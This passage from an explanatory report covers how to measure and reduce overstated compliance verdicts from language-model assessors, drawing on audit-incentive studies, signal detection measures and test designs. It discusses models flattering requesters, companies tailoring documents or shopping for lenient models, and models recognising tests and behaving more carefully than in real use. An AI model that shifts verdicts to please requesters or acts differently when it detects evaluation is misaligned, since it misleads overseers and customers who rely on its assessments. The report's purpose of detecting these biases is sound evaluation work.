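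- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it, and particulates are the soot and dust from a plant's boiler.

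| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the particulate limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent of readings above it. Across all pollutants, the colleges found about 44 per cent of readings over the limit. The share of readings that auditors reported as compliant was 29 percentage points too high, so they must have passed at least 65 per cent of the readings that were truly over (0.288 ÷ 0.443). Of the eight small models that Negi and colleagues tested on security policies, only Mistral 7B had a false-adequate rate higher than that, though misreading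 a policy is a different kind of error from inventing a pollution reading.

The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Many audit firms worked in both groups (15 of 34 in the second year), so a difference in skill between the groups can't explain this. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at one that had hired it.

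Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't separate the effect of each one. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered by itself, since the pollution levels reported by assigned auditors jumped when it began. But the changes also depend on each other, because repeat measurements alone would give auditors little reason to be honest if they could still win clients by being known as lenient.

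The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which face the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives neither plants nor officials a say in who audits whom.

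Payment may matter less when the assessed company doesn't also choose the auditor. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to multinational companies. One large auditing firm did all the audits, and the buyer nearly always decided who would pay. Auditors found 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. The difference was roughly the same as when the best-trained member of the audit team had taken four fewer training courses. Auditors also found 4 per cent fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the supplier before.

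Short and colleagues compared audits of the same supplier, so permanent differences between factories can't explain these results. But they didn't randomly assign who paid for each audit, and they had no independent measure of factory conditions, so their study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. It does cover 66 countries, and its findings agree with the trial's.

### What carries over to models

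The card industry requires online shops that accept card payments to buy and pass regular automated security scans from approved vendors. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a test shop with 35 kinds of security flaw, 29 of which a remote scan could be expected to cover. They bought scans from six vendors for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the site while it still had major flaws.

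Poor software could explain the flaws that the scanners missed, but not why some vendors issued a certificate after their scanner had detected a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database open to the internet. Rahaman and colleagues didn't vary who paid, so they can't show that the vendors were lenient to keep customers. But using software evidently doesn't guarantee a strict assessment when the company being assessed is the vendor's customer.

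IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes similar concerns about a newer compliance tool. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security reports and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper scrutiny. Delve denies this, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The allegations concern the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat, though they are not evidence about how language models behave.

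A language model earns no fee and has no contract to renew. If the prompt and the documents are the same, the verdict can't depend on who is paying. A model also doesn't become friendly with a factory manager over several visits, unless someone gives it a memory of earlier visits. But a person still chooses the model and writes the prompt, and that person often works for the assessed company or for a vendor that sells to it.

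Given the gap between o3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AI Act, a company that wanted a favourable report could get one by choosing o3 mini. A company could also choose a lenient tool unintentionally, if its compliance team tries three and keeps the one that seems to understand its policies best. A vendor whose customers renew more often after good reports has much the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors, and can act on it by changing the model or a line of the prompt.

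A lenient model is also much cheaper to find than a lenient auditor. A plant in Gujarat had to rely on an auditor's reputation and pay for a whole audit. Saha and Shukla's system costs about eight cents per requirement, so a company could run several models and keep the verdict it liked best. Suppose five models each have a false-adequate rate of 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, at least one would pass an insufficient policy 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it couldn't fall below 10 per cent.

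The assessed company also controls the documents. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their technical documentation to get a good verdict from a model. An assessment should lead to some rewriting, such as naming an owner for access reviews. But a company that can test each draft for a few cents might instead find and add reassuring phrases that change the verdict from "partly covered" to "fully covered".

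No published study appears to measure how often companies choose models, prompts or wording in this way. The Gujarat remedy would work differently on models. Taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, along with the other changes, led the same audit firms to report differently. A model would give the same verdicts whoever selected it, so the remedy would help only by stopping the assessed company from picking the most lenient one. A regulator or customer choosing the model would still need to know which models overstate compliance, and by how much.

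## How can overstatement be measured?

To avoid a lenient model, a customer or regulator needs figures that show which way each model errs, and accuracy and F1 don't.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Organisation A's policies fully cover 110 of the 1,007 requirements in Saha and Shukla's study. This example uses those counts, but the two models assessing the policies, X and Y, and their results are hypothetical. Model X correctly labels 90 per cent of the 110 as "fully covered" and wrongly gives that label to 5 per cent of the other 897. Model Y gives that label much less often.

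| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate requirements wrongly faulted (of 110) | 11 | 35 |
| Insufficient requirements wrongly passed (of 897) | 45 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 96% |
| F1 for "fully covered" | 78% | 78% |
| Share of "fully covered" verdicts that are wrong | 31% | 9% |
| Reported coverage (the truth is 10.9%) | 14.3% | 8.1% |

Both accuracies look excellent, but a program that never answered "fully covered" would score 89 per cent. F1 doesn't separate the models at all. If T is the number of adequate requirements that a model correctly passes, then

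F1 = 2T / (2T + wrong passes + false gaps)

The formula adds the two kinds of error together, so it doesn't show in which direction the model errs. But a company that relied on Model X would close 144 files, 45 of which contain a gap.

Real models can also have nearly the same F1 but err in opposite directions. On the AI Act test by Marino and colleagues, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.846 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.845. Someone choosing by F1 would treat them as interchangeable, although GPT-4o leaned well toward leniency and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly toward strictness.

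Simple agreement with experts is no better a measure. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared models' marks for answers to trivia questions with those of human graders. Some models agreed with the humans on more than 90 per cent of answers but still gave total scores more than 10 points away from theirs. Recall can mislead even more. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026), a test based on a German security standard, GPT-4o mini found every item that needed "very high" integrity protection, but only because it used that label too freely.

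### Measures that show direction

For yes-or-no verdicts, the basic measures are the false-adequate rate and the false-gap rate. The false-adequate rate, *a*, is the share of insufficient cases called adequate. The false-gap rate, *g*, is the share of adequate cases reported as having a gap. For Model X, *a* is 5 per cent and *g* is 10 per cent. For Model Y, *a* is 0.8 per cent and *g* is 32 per cent.

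For graded verdicts, such as a score from 1 to 5, the simplest measures are the share of cases that the model scores above the reference and the share it scores below. Signed error, the average of the model's score minus the reference score, also reflects the size of the mistakes.

A signed error near zero can hide large mistakes that cancel out, so it should appear beside the mean absolute error, which ignores direction. The two together show how much a model errs each way. Let U be the points by which the model scores too high and D the points by which it scores too low, each averaged over all cases. The absolute error is U + D and the signed error is U − D. On the AI Act, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an absolute error of 0.625 and a signed error of −0.108, so it made sizeable errors in both directions, with U at 0.26 and D at 0.37. For o3 mini, U is 0.76 and D is 0.02.

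Signed error suits the labels "not covered", "partly covered" and "fully covered" less well. If they count as 0, 1 and 2, upgrading a policy from "not" to "partly" adds the same error as upgrading it from "partly" to "fully", although only the second mistake ends the review. A better report gives all nine counts in a table, with the expert labels as rows and the model's labels as columns, because readers can calculate every other measure from them.

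The false-adequate rate also depends on which insufficient cases the test includes. When Thakur and colleagues sorted wrong trivia answers by type, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98 per cent of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34 per cent of those that were incomplete, such as "Edward" where the answer was "Edward VI". Llama 3 70B rejected 97 per cent of the first type and 23 per cent of the second. Incomplete answers resemble partly covered requirements, so a lenient model would probably look strict on a test whose insufficient policies were all off-topic. Reporting separate rates for "partly covered" and "not covered" cases would prevent this.

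Showing that the rate is low also takes many cases. If a model judges none of 30 insufficient policies adequate, its true false-adequate rate could still be almost 10 per cent, because a model with that rate would make no mistakes on 30 such policies about one time in twenty.

### Ability and strictness

A model can have a high false-adequate rate because it can't tell good policies from bad ones, or because it can but sets a low bar for calling a policy adequate. Raising the bar helps much only in the second case. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can separate the two causes.

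The theory treats each policy as giving the model some amount of evidence that it is adequate. The model answers "adequate" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amounts for adequate policies form one bell curve, and those for insufficient policies form another, lower down. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28), then

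d′ = z(1 − g) − z(a)

c = −½ × [z(1 − g) + z(a)]

When "adequate" is the positive answer, a positive c indicates strictness and a negative c indicates leniency. The signs are reversed in papers where "violation" is the positive answer.

Models X and Y both have a d′ of 2.9, so by this measure they are equally able to tell adequate cases from insufficient ones. Y is stricter, with a c of 0.97 compared with 0.18 for X. X is also slightly strict, and it overstated the company's coverage only because insufficient cases outnumber adequate ones by eight to one. An inflated coverage total is therefore not evidence of a lenient threshold.

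The same calculation, applied to the rounded error rates on clear cases, adds to the results of Raad and colleagues, whose four judges compared chatbot answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

| Judge | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Fanar | 1.7 | −1.5 |

Gemini and Grok separate the cases about equally well, though Grok approves slightly more readily. Fanar approves far more readily than the others and is also worse at separating the cases. Even with a neutral threshold, it would err on about 20 per cent of cases in each direction, roughly twice GPT-4o mini's rate.

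Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that a criterion calculated this way depends on the benchmark's mix of examples and can't be compared across benchmarks. They built a set of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a fixed rule to compute how much each action would help. Among the 44 open models they tested, two releases of Mistral Small fell on opposite sides of neutral although both have 24 billion parameters, so strictness evidently doesn't depend on size alone. Compliance has no such common scale, so the fair comparison is between models that judged the same policies.

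A model may also look strict because it favours the word "no". To check this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking for example "Is using the tool a mistake?" A preference for "no" raises the apparent threshold under the ordinary wording and lowers it under the reversed one, so the average of the two is the real threshold and half the difference is the size of the preference. This preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution in four models, while the other 12 remained cautious without it. A compliance test could ask both "Is this policy adequate?" and "Does this policy have a gap?", because a model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself.

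*Judging the Judges* has another measure of leniency, based on a simpler assumption. A judge either applies the marking rules correctly, with probability P_c, or guesses. When it guesses, it answers "correct" with probability P₊, whatever the truth. In the notation used here, the algebra reduces to

P_c = 1 − a − g

P₊ = a / (a + g)

P₊ exceeds 0.5 whenever the false-adequate rate is higher than the false-gap rate. Thakur and colleagues used 11 language models as judges, and ten had a P₊ above 0.5, ranging from 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the values.

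Models X and Y have the same d′, but P_c is 0.85 for X and 0.67 for Y, which makes Y look less able. The results differ because d′ assumes that a model compares graded evidence with a threshold, while P_c assumes that it either knows the answer or guesses. A single pair of error rates can't show which assumption is more accurate, so a report that gives either measure should also give a and g.

### From reported coverage to true coverage

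Managers often want one number, the share of requirements that their policies cover. Model X's answer of 14.3 per cent is too high, but anyone who knows its error rates can correct it. If the true share is θ, the reported share r consists of adequate cases that the model recognised and insufficient cases that it wrongly passed:

r = (1 − g)θ + a(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

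θ = (r − a) / (1 − a − g)

For Model X, the true share is (0.143 − 0.050) / 0.85 = 0.109. The correction changes only the total and doesn't show which 45 of the 144 "fully covered" verdicts are wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for model judges and show that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below a / (a + g) and too low when the true share is above it. This break-even point is the same quantity as P₊, and for Model X it is 33 per cent. At the organisations that Negi and colleagues studied, auditors found that 61 per cent of controls conformed, so Model X would understate coverage, reporting 57 per cent. With the same error rates, it would overstate coverage at a company where fewer than 33 per cent of controls conformed.

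The trivia judges fit this pattern. Humans marked about 70 per cent of the answers correct. GPT-4 Turbo was a lenient marker by its P₊ of 0.69, but the average score it gave was about one point below the humans'. Llama 3 70B, with a P₊ of 0.90, gave an average score almost three points above the humans'.

Both a and g are estimates from a calibration set, a sample of cases that experts have also judged. Suppose experts judged 100 adequate and 100 insufficient cases to calibrate Model X. The simplest version of Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95 per cent margin of about 5.2 percentage points either way on the corrected share. With 50 adequate and 150 insufficient cases, the same total, the margin would be about 4.6 points. Most requirements at this organisation are insufficiently met, so most of the uncertainty in the corrected share comes from the estimate of the false-adequate rate.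 Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction works badly for weak models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For Mistral 7B in Negi and colleagues' test, the denominator is about 0.09, so a one-point error in the reported share would move the corrected share by 11 points.

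The error rates also have to hold for the new documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to comparisons between human peer reviews, using error rates measured on comparisons that involved AI reviews. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption". The assumption could easily fail in compliance work. Organisation A had 421 partly covered requirements. If all of Model X's 45 wrong passes were among them, the model passed 10.7 per cent of the partly covered requirements and none of the uncovered ones. At a company with 800 partly covered requirements and 97 uncovered ones, the same pass rates would produce a false-adequate rate of 9.5 per cent, and a correction based on 5 per cent would leave much of the overstatement in place.

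### Tests with known answers

Expert verdicts are expensive, and experts disagree about them. Another approach is to take a policy that clearly meets a requirement and weaken it in a known way. For example, a tester could delete "each quarter" from "The head of IT reviews every user account, including contractors' accounts, each quarter". If the policy must state a frequency to meet the requirement, the model's verdict should fall from "fully covered" to "partly covered".

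Removing a fact completely from a document is difficult. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes, 298 of which differed by a removed fact. About a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place in a note. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 44 per cent failed the checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Complete removal is likely to be harder in a policy collection of 80,000 words, since one document may set the review frequency for all the others. Someone has to search the whole collection for other traces of the removed fact.

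The deletion must also affect whether the requirement is met. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of deliberately altered contracts, contains examples of edits that do and do not meet this condition. Changing "shall receive overtime pay" to "may receive overtime compensation as determined by management" breaks American labour law. Changing a promise to comply with employment law into a promise of "reasonable efforts" to comply weakens the contract without clearly breaking any law. A test that counted the second edit as a violation would score a correct answer of "adequate" as an overstatement.

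The model then judges the original and the damaged copy in separate conversations.

| Original | Damaged copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Insufficient | The model responded to the deletion |
| Adequate | Adequate | Overstatement |
| Insufficient | Insufficient | Too strict on the original, so no evidence about the deletion |
| Insufficient | Adequate | Wrong twice, probably by chance |

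The judge also needs to be tested on the original notes, because the share of damaged notes it flags can make it look more accurate than it is. In the clinical test, two judge designs that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40 and 42 per cent of the notes with a missing fact, but they also flagged 32 per cent of the intact notes. Across all eight designs, when a fact was missing, the judge scored the damaged note below its original 50 to 63 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. When the researchers had added or altered something, it did so 79 to 94 per cent of the time. The judge was a GPT model with its reasoning switched off, so current models may do better.

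Researchers can also keep the policy fixed and change the requirement. A policy of quarterly reviews meets a requirement for reviews at least every six months but not one for monthly reviews, so the model's verdict should change. Sadhu and colleagues swapped in a rule from an unrelated field, which shows whether the verdict changes but not whether the new verdict is correct.

Any such test needs a baseline for chance. If a model answers "compliant" with probability p before the change and q after it, unrelated verdicts would differ with probability

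p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A model that gives each of two answers half the time would change 50 per cent of its verdicts by chance alone. Llama Guard answered "compliant" 98.5 per cent of the time before the changes and 99.6 per cent after, so chance alone would change only 1.9 per cent of its verdicts. In fact, 1.3 per cent changed. This rate is low mainly because Llama Guard almost always answered "compliant".

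The opposite check is to reword a policy without changing its meaning. "Every three months, the head of IT checks all user accounts, contractors' included" should get the same verdict as the original. The model in Voicu's study changed its answer for about a fifth of rewordings. If a model's verdict changes for 20 per cent of harmless rewordings and 25 per cent of real deletions, it is barely responding to the deletions.

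Test documents should also exclude anyone else's verdict, unless the test is measuring that verdict's effect. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), the same model auditor scored 60.3 per cent when working from raw documentation and 4.1 per cent when working from reports on the same episodes. The reports included a conclusion from earlier in the process, and deleting that clause raised the score by 41.2 points. A policy's claim that it complies could have a similar effect.

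### Changing only the requester

A test for sycophancy would keep the documents identical and change only the requester, which takes one added sentence:

| Requester | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Our office is moving to another floor of the building next month." |
| Owner | "I wrote this policy and hope to get us certified next month." |
| Outside auditor | "I am the outside auditor of the company that wrote this policy." |
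| Rival | "I work for a competitor and want to find faults in this policy." |

The neutral prompt has a sentence of its own because any extra text may affect a verdict. The instructions should define "fully covered" in the same words in every prompt. Otherwise, a model could reasonably assume that an auditor wants a higher standard of proof, and the resulting difference in verdicts wouldn't be sycophancy.

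*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) is a good model for the design, although it varied the preceding conversation and not the requester. Three open models checked mathematical solutions, sometimes after auditing and repairing a different solution in the same conversation. The task text stayed byte-for-byte identical. After an audit and repair, the models reported errors in correct solutions 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points less often than after an unrelated exchange of similar length. This held for all three models under all five wordings of the task.

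Several features of that study would carry over. On one model, the unrelated exchange raised false alarms by 1.6 points, so a comparison with no added text would have mixed this effect with the one being studied. Some of the smaller effects appeared under one wording but not another, which is a good reason to use several wordings. The researchers also tested flawed solutions, which let them calculate d′ and c. The criterion moved toward leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, while d′ showed no change that survived statistical correction. The test for d′ was only half as sensitive, though, so it may have missed a small change. A tool that reviews and repairs one policy after another in a single conversation may also become more lenient, so each test case needs a fresh conversation.

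A requester experiment therefore needs adequate policies as well as insufficient ones. If a model's judgments shift toward what the requester wants to hear, the owner's prompt should raise the false-adequate rate and lower the false-gap rate, and the rival's prompt should do the reverse. If the owner's prompt raised both rates, the model would be reading less accurately rather than flattering the owner.

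Because every policy appears under every prompt, the analysis can compare each case with itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model judges 300 insufficient policies under the neutral prompt and the owner's prompt:

| | Owner: adequate | Owner: gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: adequate | 15 | 12 |
| Neutral: gap | 30 | 243 |

The false-adequate rate rises from 9 per cent (27 of 300) to 15 per cent (45 of 300). McNemar's test uses only the 42 cases in which the verdict changed. If the owner's sentence had no effect, a verdict would be as likely to move up as down, and the 42 changes should split roughly 21 to 21. The test statistic is

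(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

With so few changes, calculating the exact probability is safer than approximating it. If upward and downward changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur about 0.8 per cent of the time. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 10. Ordinary variation between runs can explain the 12 downward changes, because verdicts near the threshold vary from run to run.

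This result is weaker evidence if the researchers made many comparisons. Comparing three requesters with the neutral prompt on two models makes six comparisons. Holm's correction, which Mazaheri and Mazaheri used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.0083. The example's p-value is just below that threshold, but it would be too high with eight comparisons. McNemar's test also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases came from ten companies, a model that misread one company's policies could make many related errors. The analysis should then resample whole companies rather than single cases.

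### Disputed cases and repeated runs

Experts often disagree about borderline cases, so it helps to keep their original labels and calculate error rates separately for unanimous and disputed cases. A model that passes insufficient policies only where the experts first disagreed is probably using a different threshold for sufficiency, whereas one that passes policies every expert had judged insufficient has overstated coverage.

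Another check is to reread a sample of the model's apparent errors. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, one researcher reviewed 50 cases in which a model had reported an error in a solution labeled correct. The model was wrong in 41. In eight, it took a stricter but defensible reading, and in one the reference label looked mistaken. The share of defensible readings would probably be higher in compliance, where the rules are less exact than arithmetic.

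Marino and colleagues used a more formal method, the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts at least about as well as that expert did. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none. The test doesn't show whether a model errs toward leniency or strictness, and the seven that failed include both the lenient o3 mini and the mildly strict o3.

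Models also give different verdicts on the same case from one run to the next. In the clinical test, the judges gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93 per cent of the time. Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran each case eight times with some randomness in the model's output, because a single fixed answer can't show that a model has become, say, 5 per cent more likely to pass a policy. But repeated runs on one policy aren't independent, so counting them separately would turn 300 cases into 2,400 and make trivial differences look significant. The clinical researchers avoided this by taking the majority verdict on each note before any statistical test.

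Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, must stay the same throughout. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found in 168,000 trials on three models that raising the temperature both improved sensitivity and moved the criterion. Two models tested at different temperatures could therefore differ only because of the temperature.

### Missing evidence and recognised tests

A test should let the model answer "evidence missing" as well as "adequate" or "insufficient", because the files sometimes don't contain enough to decide and the model would otherwise have to guess. A policy that receives this answer shouldn't pass. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar outcome, "Unable to Assess", which carries the same restrictions as a failure until the missing audit meeting takes place.

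Allowing the answer "evidence missing" complicates the scoring, because a model could avoid every overstatement by always giving that answer. Suppose a model answers "evidence missing" on 100 of 300 insufficient policies and rates 20 of the other 200 as adequate. Its false-adequate rate is 6.7 per cent of all 300 cases and 10 per cent of the 200 it decided. A fair report gives both figures, along with how often the model answered "evidence missing" when the evidence was in the files. Testers can check that the model uses the answer properly by withholding a document that the policy refers to, such as an appendix that sets the review frequency.

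Finally, a model may recognise a test and judge more carefully than it would in real work. The rival's sentence is especially likely to reveal the test, since competitors rarely identify themselves. A customer thinking of dropping a supplier would also hope for faults, and would be a more natural requester. Real policies with small edits are less conspicuous than invented companies, and testers can mix them into ordinary work. Where a model's reasoning is visible, testers can search it for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the rest. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that it didn't.

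The most direct safeguard is for an expert to take a random sample of cases from everyday use and judge each one again without seeing the model's answer. If an expert rechecked 50 of Model X's 144 "fully covered" verdicts, about 16 would be wrong, which is enough to reveal the problem with the closed files. But estimating the false-adequate rate also requires sampling the gaps that the model reported, because the rate is a share of all insufficient cases and most of those are among the reported gaps.

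## What reduces overstatement, and at what cost?

The easiest way to make a lenient model stricter is to ask for stricter scores in the prompt. Marino and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which had given AI Act documentation much higher scores than the experts did on a scale from 1 to 5. Their usual prompt asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". In further runs they asked for "harsh but fair" scores, gave no instruction about tone, or left out the text of the Act. The last two columns of the table split the absolute error into its upward and downward parts.

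| Prompt | Signed error | Mean absolute error | Points too high | Points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous but fair | +0.458 | 0.558 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| No instruction about tone | +0.492 | 0.575 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Harsh but fair | +0.125 | 0.642 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Text of the Act left out | +0.583 | 0.717 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The harsh prompt reduced the signed error by almost three quarters, but mostly by adding understatement. Overstatement fell by 0.13 points and understatement rose by 0.21 points.

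Subtracting a third of a point from each of GPT-4o's usual scores would have worked slightly better than the harsh prompt. It gives the same signed error, with a mean absolute error of about 0.61, and keeps the excerpts in the same order. Under the harsh prompt, the correlation between GPT-4o's ranking and the experts' fell from 0.842 to 0.791. The prompt made GPT-4o stricter but no better at telling good documentation from bad. A company that fears hidden gaps far more than wasted work may still want stricter scoring, though these results come from one 2024 model on 120 excerpts.

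Supplying the text of the Act reduced the errors in both directions, and the only drawback was a longer prompt. Someone who asks whether a policy meets a standard without pasting in the clause won't get that improvement.

### Several judges and a veto

If one model is too lenient, a company could ask several and take a vote. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming, which is very different from compliance. Fourteen models wrote comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent invalid. Some of the invalid comments proposed a wrong fix, and others referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

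Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments (in this report's terms, a false-gap rate below 4 per cent) but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid ones (a false-adequate rate above 75 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, rejected 53.5 per cent of the invalid comments but also 16 per cent of the valid ones. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

A majority vote rejected only 19 per cent of the invalid comments, because the judges tended to miss the same ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught those.

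Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges do. It rejected 31 per cent of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid ones. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would reject about 23 of them along with about 42 valid comments, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be wrong. It would accept the other 52 or so invalid comments.

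Even so, the veto estimated the share of valid comments to within 2.8 percentage points for each of the six models with human labels, because the 42 wrong rejections and the 52 wrong acceptances nearly cancel. With a different mix of cases they wouldn't. At Saha and Shukla's Organisation A, whose policies fully cover 11 per cent of requirements, a veto with the same error rates would put coverage at 72 per cent. Jain and colleagues used their human labels to settle on four votes, and a company would need its own labelled cases to choose the number.

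The judges also need to work separately. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first if it reads the first model's verdict of "adequate".

### Correcting the total

Jain and colleagues got a closer estimate by modelling each judge's mistakes. Let θᵢ be the true share of model i's comments that are valid, and let aⱼ and gⱼ be judge j's false-adequate and false-gap rates. The share of model i's comments that judge j accepts should then be

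rᵢⱼ = (1 − gⱼ)θᵢ + aⱼ(1 − θᵢ)

This is the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen formula, written once for each pair of writer and judge. The method has four steps:

1. All 14 judges label the comments of all 14 writers, which gives 196 observed values of r.
2. Experts label the comments of a few writers. This fixes θ for those writers and gives a first estimate of every judge's error rates.
3. A program searches for the 42 unknown values (14 θs, 14 as and 14 gs) that best reproduce the observed shares, with a penalty for straying from the experts' figures. The penalty is ten times as heavy for a as for g, since the judges' main weakness was accepting invalid comments.
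4. For a new writer, the judges label its comments and the program runs again, with no new human labels.

The expert labels are essential because, if judges accept 95 per cent of the comments, the observed shares alone can't show whether the comments are very good or the judges are lenient. Without any labels, the worst error was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one writer, the method matched the veto. With labels for five, it estimated the sixth writer's share to within 1.2 points on average. An earlier project had already labelled one set of comments, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours.

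That 1.2 is the error in an overall share, so a company still wouldn't know which files to reopen, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The method also assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whoever wrote the material. That may not hold in a compliance version, where companies would take the place of the writers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-gap rate under PACE was about three times as high at one organisation as at the other.

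### Counting missing evidence as a gap

Under Ross and Pillitteri's scheme, human assessors answer "other than satisfied" when the evidence is inconclusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar scheme for models in *ContextLens*. The model answers questions about separate provisions, with "not sure" or "none of the above" among the options. Fixed rules, not the model, then turn the answers into an overall verdict of "permitted", "prohibited" or, for some cases, "not applicable". If provisions conflict, a special condition (on children's data, for instance) overrides an ordinary provision, which overrides a general principle.

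All eight models that Li and colleagues compared became more accurate on 600 invented cases under the AI Act. GPT-4o mini rose from 71 to 88 per cent and GPT-5 from 75 to 86. But seven of the eight got worse on 628 real cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If we assume the models always answered "permitted" or "prohibited", we can use the published accuracy and F1 scores to estimate how the numbers of overstatements (wrong "permitted" answers) and false gaps (wrong "prohibited" answers) changed.

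| Model (direct question → ContextLens) | Permitted cases called prohibited (of 150) | Prohibited cases called permitted (of 478) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 24 → 36 | 25 → 15 |
| GPT-4o | 7 → 30 | 42 → 37 |
| GPT-5 | 18 → 56 | 60 → 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 → 52 | 28 → 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 → 53 | 56 → 67 |

All five models reported many more false gaps, but only the two GPT-4o models overstated noticeably less. The trade-off was reasonable for GPT-4o mini, which made 10 fewer overstatements and reported 12 more false gaps. GPT-5 made 2 fewer overstatements and reported 38 more false gaps.

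One of Gemini's mistakes shows how this happens. Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told its users by email and on its website, which the benchmark labels "permitted". The GDPR requires at least one lawful basis for using personal data. Gemini answered "no" on consent and legal obligation, and "not sure" on whether a contract made the processing necessary. Since no answer established a lawful basis, the rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues think that verdict may be defensible. "Undecided", with a question to Microsoft about the contract, would have been more useful than "permitted" or "prohibited".

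The default also can't apply to every missing fact. GPT-4o mini reported at least one unknown in 99 per cent of the GDPR cases, and about five per case on average, so a rule that failed every incomplete case would fail nearly all of them. It makes more sense to reserve "not met" for facts that the requirement itself makes essential, such as the review frequency in an access policy. The input for each GDPR case also grew about twentyfold, which increased the computing needed.

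### What a bound on bias guarantees

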